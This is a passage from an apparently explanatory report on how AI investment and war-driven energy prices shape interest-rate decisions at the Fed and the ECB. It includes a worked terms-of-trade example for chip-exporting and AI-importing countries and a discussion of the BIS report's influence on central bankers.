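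AI seems to have become more important to the Fed in November. Inflation had accelerated in October, and many members of the Fed's committee signalled support for further rate increases, Rugaber reported, while several of them blamed AI for part of the inflation. On 19 November, Schneider reported that the Fed was expected to raise its rate by another quarter of a point at its meeting on 8–9 December.

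It is hard to say how much the Fed is restraining the economy. The midpoint of its target range for interest rates is only about 0.2 percentage points above the 3.7% inflation rate that Warsh cited in August. If people expect inflation to stay there, the real interest rate is close to zero, which is low if r-star is around 1%. If they expect inflation of 2.5%, the real rate is about 1.4%. Warsh said in October that financial conditions had become tighter, but he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight".

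The Fed will soon have fewer regular chances to change its rate. It will keep eight meetings a year, but one in 2027 will deal only with long-term strategy, and Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028. These meetings could be a good time to discuss how AI is affecting productivity. But if the Fed moves a quarter of a point at a time, it can raise its rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in six meetings, compared with 2 points in eight. It would have to take larger steps or call extra meetings to respond as quickly as before.

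### Why the answer differs by country

AI has raised chip prices and the war has raised energy prices, and both have changed countries' terms of trade. A country that exports chips and imports oil gains from higher chip prices but loses from higher energy prices.

Suppose three countries each produce $1,000 of goods and services, export $400 and import $400, including $80 of energy. The first exports $150 of AI chips, the second neither buys nor sells AI goods, and the third imports $20 of them. The price of AI goods then rises by 40% and the price of energy by 50%, while other prices and all quantities stay the same.

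| | Chip exporter | No trade in AI goods | AI equipment importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings from chips | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Extra cost of AI equipment | $0 | $0 | $8 |
| Extra cost of energy | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Change in national income | +$20 | −$40 | −$48 |
| Change in terms of trade | +4.5% | −9% | −11% |

The chip exporter's average export price rises by 15% and its average import price by 10%. Its terms of trade therefore improve by 4.5% (1.15 ÷ 1.10), although it produces no more than before.

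Korea, Taiwan (which the BIS calls Chinese Taipei), Malaysia and Singapore gain from higher prices for AI exports, but some of them also lost a lot from the war. The BIS reports that Korea and Malaysia bought 60–70% of their oil from the Gulf. After the war began, the dollar's rise lasted longer against Asian currencies than against others, which the BIS attributes to Asia's dependence on Middle Eastern energy. Currency traders seem to have given more weight that spring to higher oil prices than to the gains from higher chip prices.

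A country can also gain while most of its households lose. This is a particular risk in Korea, where five firms earned 43% of export revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If the chip companies in the example keep $45 of their extra $60 as profit and pay the other $15 to workers, households receive $15 more but may pay up to $40 more for energy. The central bank would see booming exports and weak consumer spending at the same time.

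In that situation, a central bank should look at what the companies do with the money. If they build new factories at home, they will compete for local workers, and the central bank may need to raise its rate. If they save the money or invest it abroad, there will be little extra demand to restrain. A stronger currency would also help by making imported fuel cheaper.

For a country that imports AI equipment but does not produce it, higher prices are more like a second energy shock. They raise costs and leave people with less to spend on other things. A higher policy rate would not make servers cheaper, so the central bank has a better case for looking through the increase, provided wages and other prices do not rise too.

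Lane points out that the United States imports far more high-tech goods than it exports. But it also has the data centres and many of the shareholders who have become richer, so much of the pressure on prices comes from domestic spending, which the Fed can reduce. AI is therefore a better reason to raise rates in the United States than in most other countries.

Europe has much less AI spending. Lane expects European investment and energy demand to rise relatively little if AI activity stays concentrated in the United States and China, though Europe would still pay more for the commodities and goods that AI companies buy. Lagarde acknowledged at Sintra that Europe was behind on AI investment, according to The Next Web. The BIS found that the war had raised investors' inflation expectations most in Europe, because it is more exposed to energy shocks. Energy is therefore a much more likely reason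 than AI for any ECB rate increase in 2026.

Slow adoption would also delay the benefits. Two thirds of the firms in an ECB survey said their employees used AI, but only 7% of firms made significant use of it. ECB staff estimated that AI might add 0.3–0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade if it spread quickly, and about 0.2 if it spread as slowly as earlier technologies. Either way, the ECB has less reason than the Fed to base its rate on AI's possible effects.

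### How much influence did the BIS have?

Reuters quoted the BIS report's comparison with earlier investment booms in an article about the Sintra forum, but none of the central bankers quoted in that article referred to the report.

Some central bankers had similar views before the June report. Powell made his remark about AI investment in October 2025, and Barr, Jefferson and Daly all spoke in February, so the report can't have been the source of their opinions.

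It is harder to tell whether the BIS report influenced statements made after June. Warsh said in November that Fed staff had begun to evaluate different scenarios for AI, which resembles the BIS's advice to prepare for a wide range of scenarios. But central banks often use scenarios when they are unsure about the future, and Warsh had his own task force working on AI. None of the 18 footnotes in his Jackson Hole speech cites the BIS report.

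Lane and the BIS probably agree partly because they have read the same economists. Like the BIS, Lane discusses the "weakest link" limit on growth. He also describes how optimism about AI could either raise investment enough to justify itself or collapse, which is close to the argument in Caballero's paper.

Central banks can also influence the BIS. Rate-setters meet there regularly, so its economists hear their concerns before writing their reports. Those meetings could have changed a few minds about AI, at the BIS or at central banks, without anyone citing a source.
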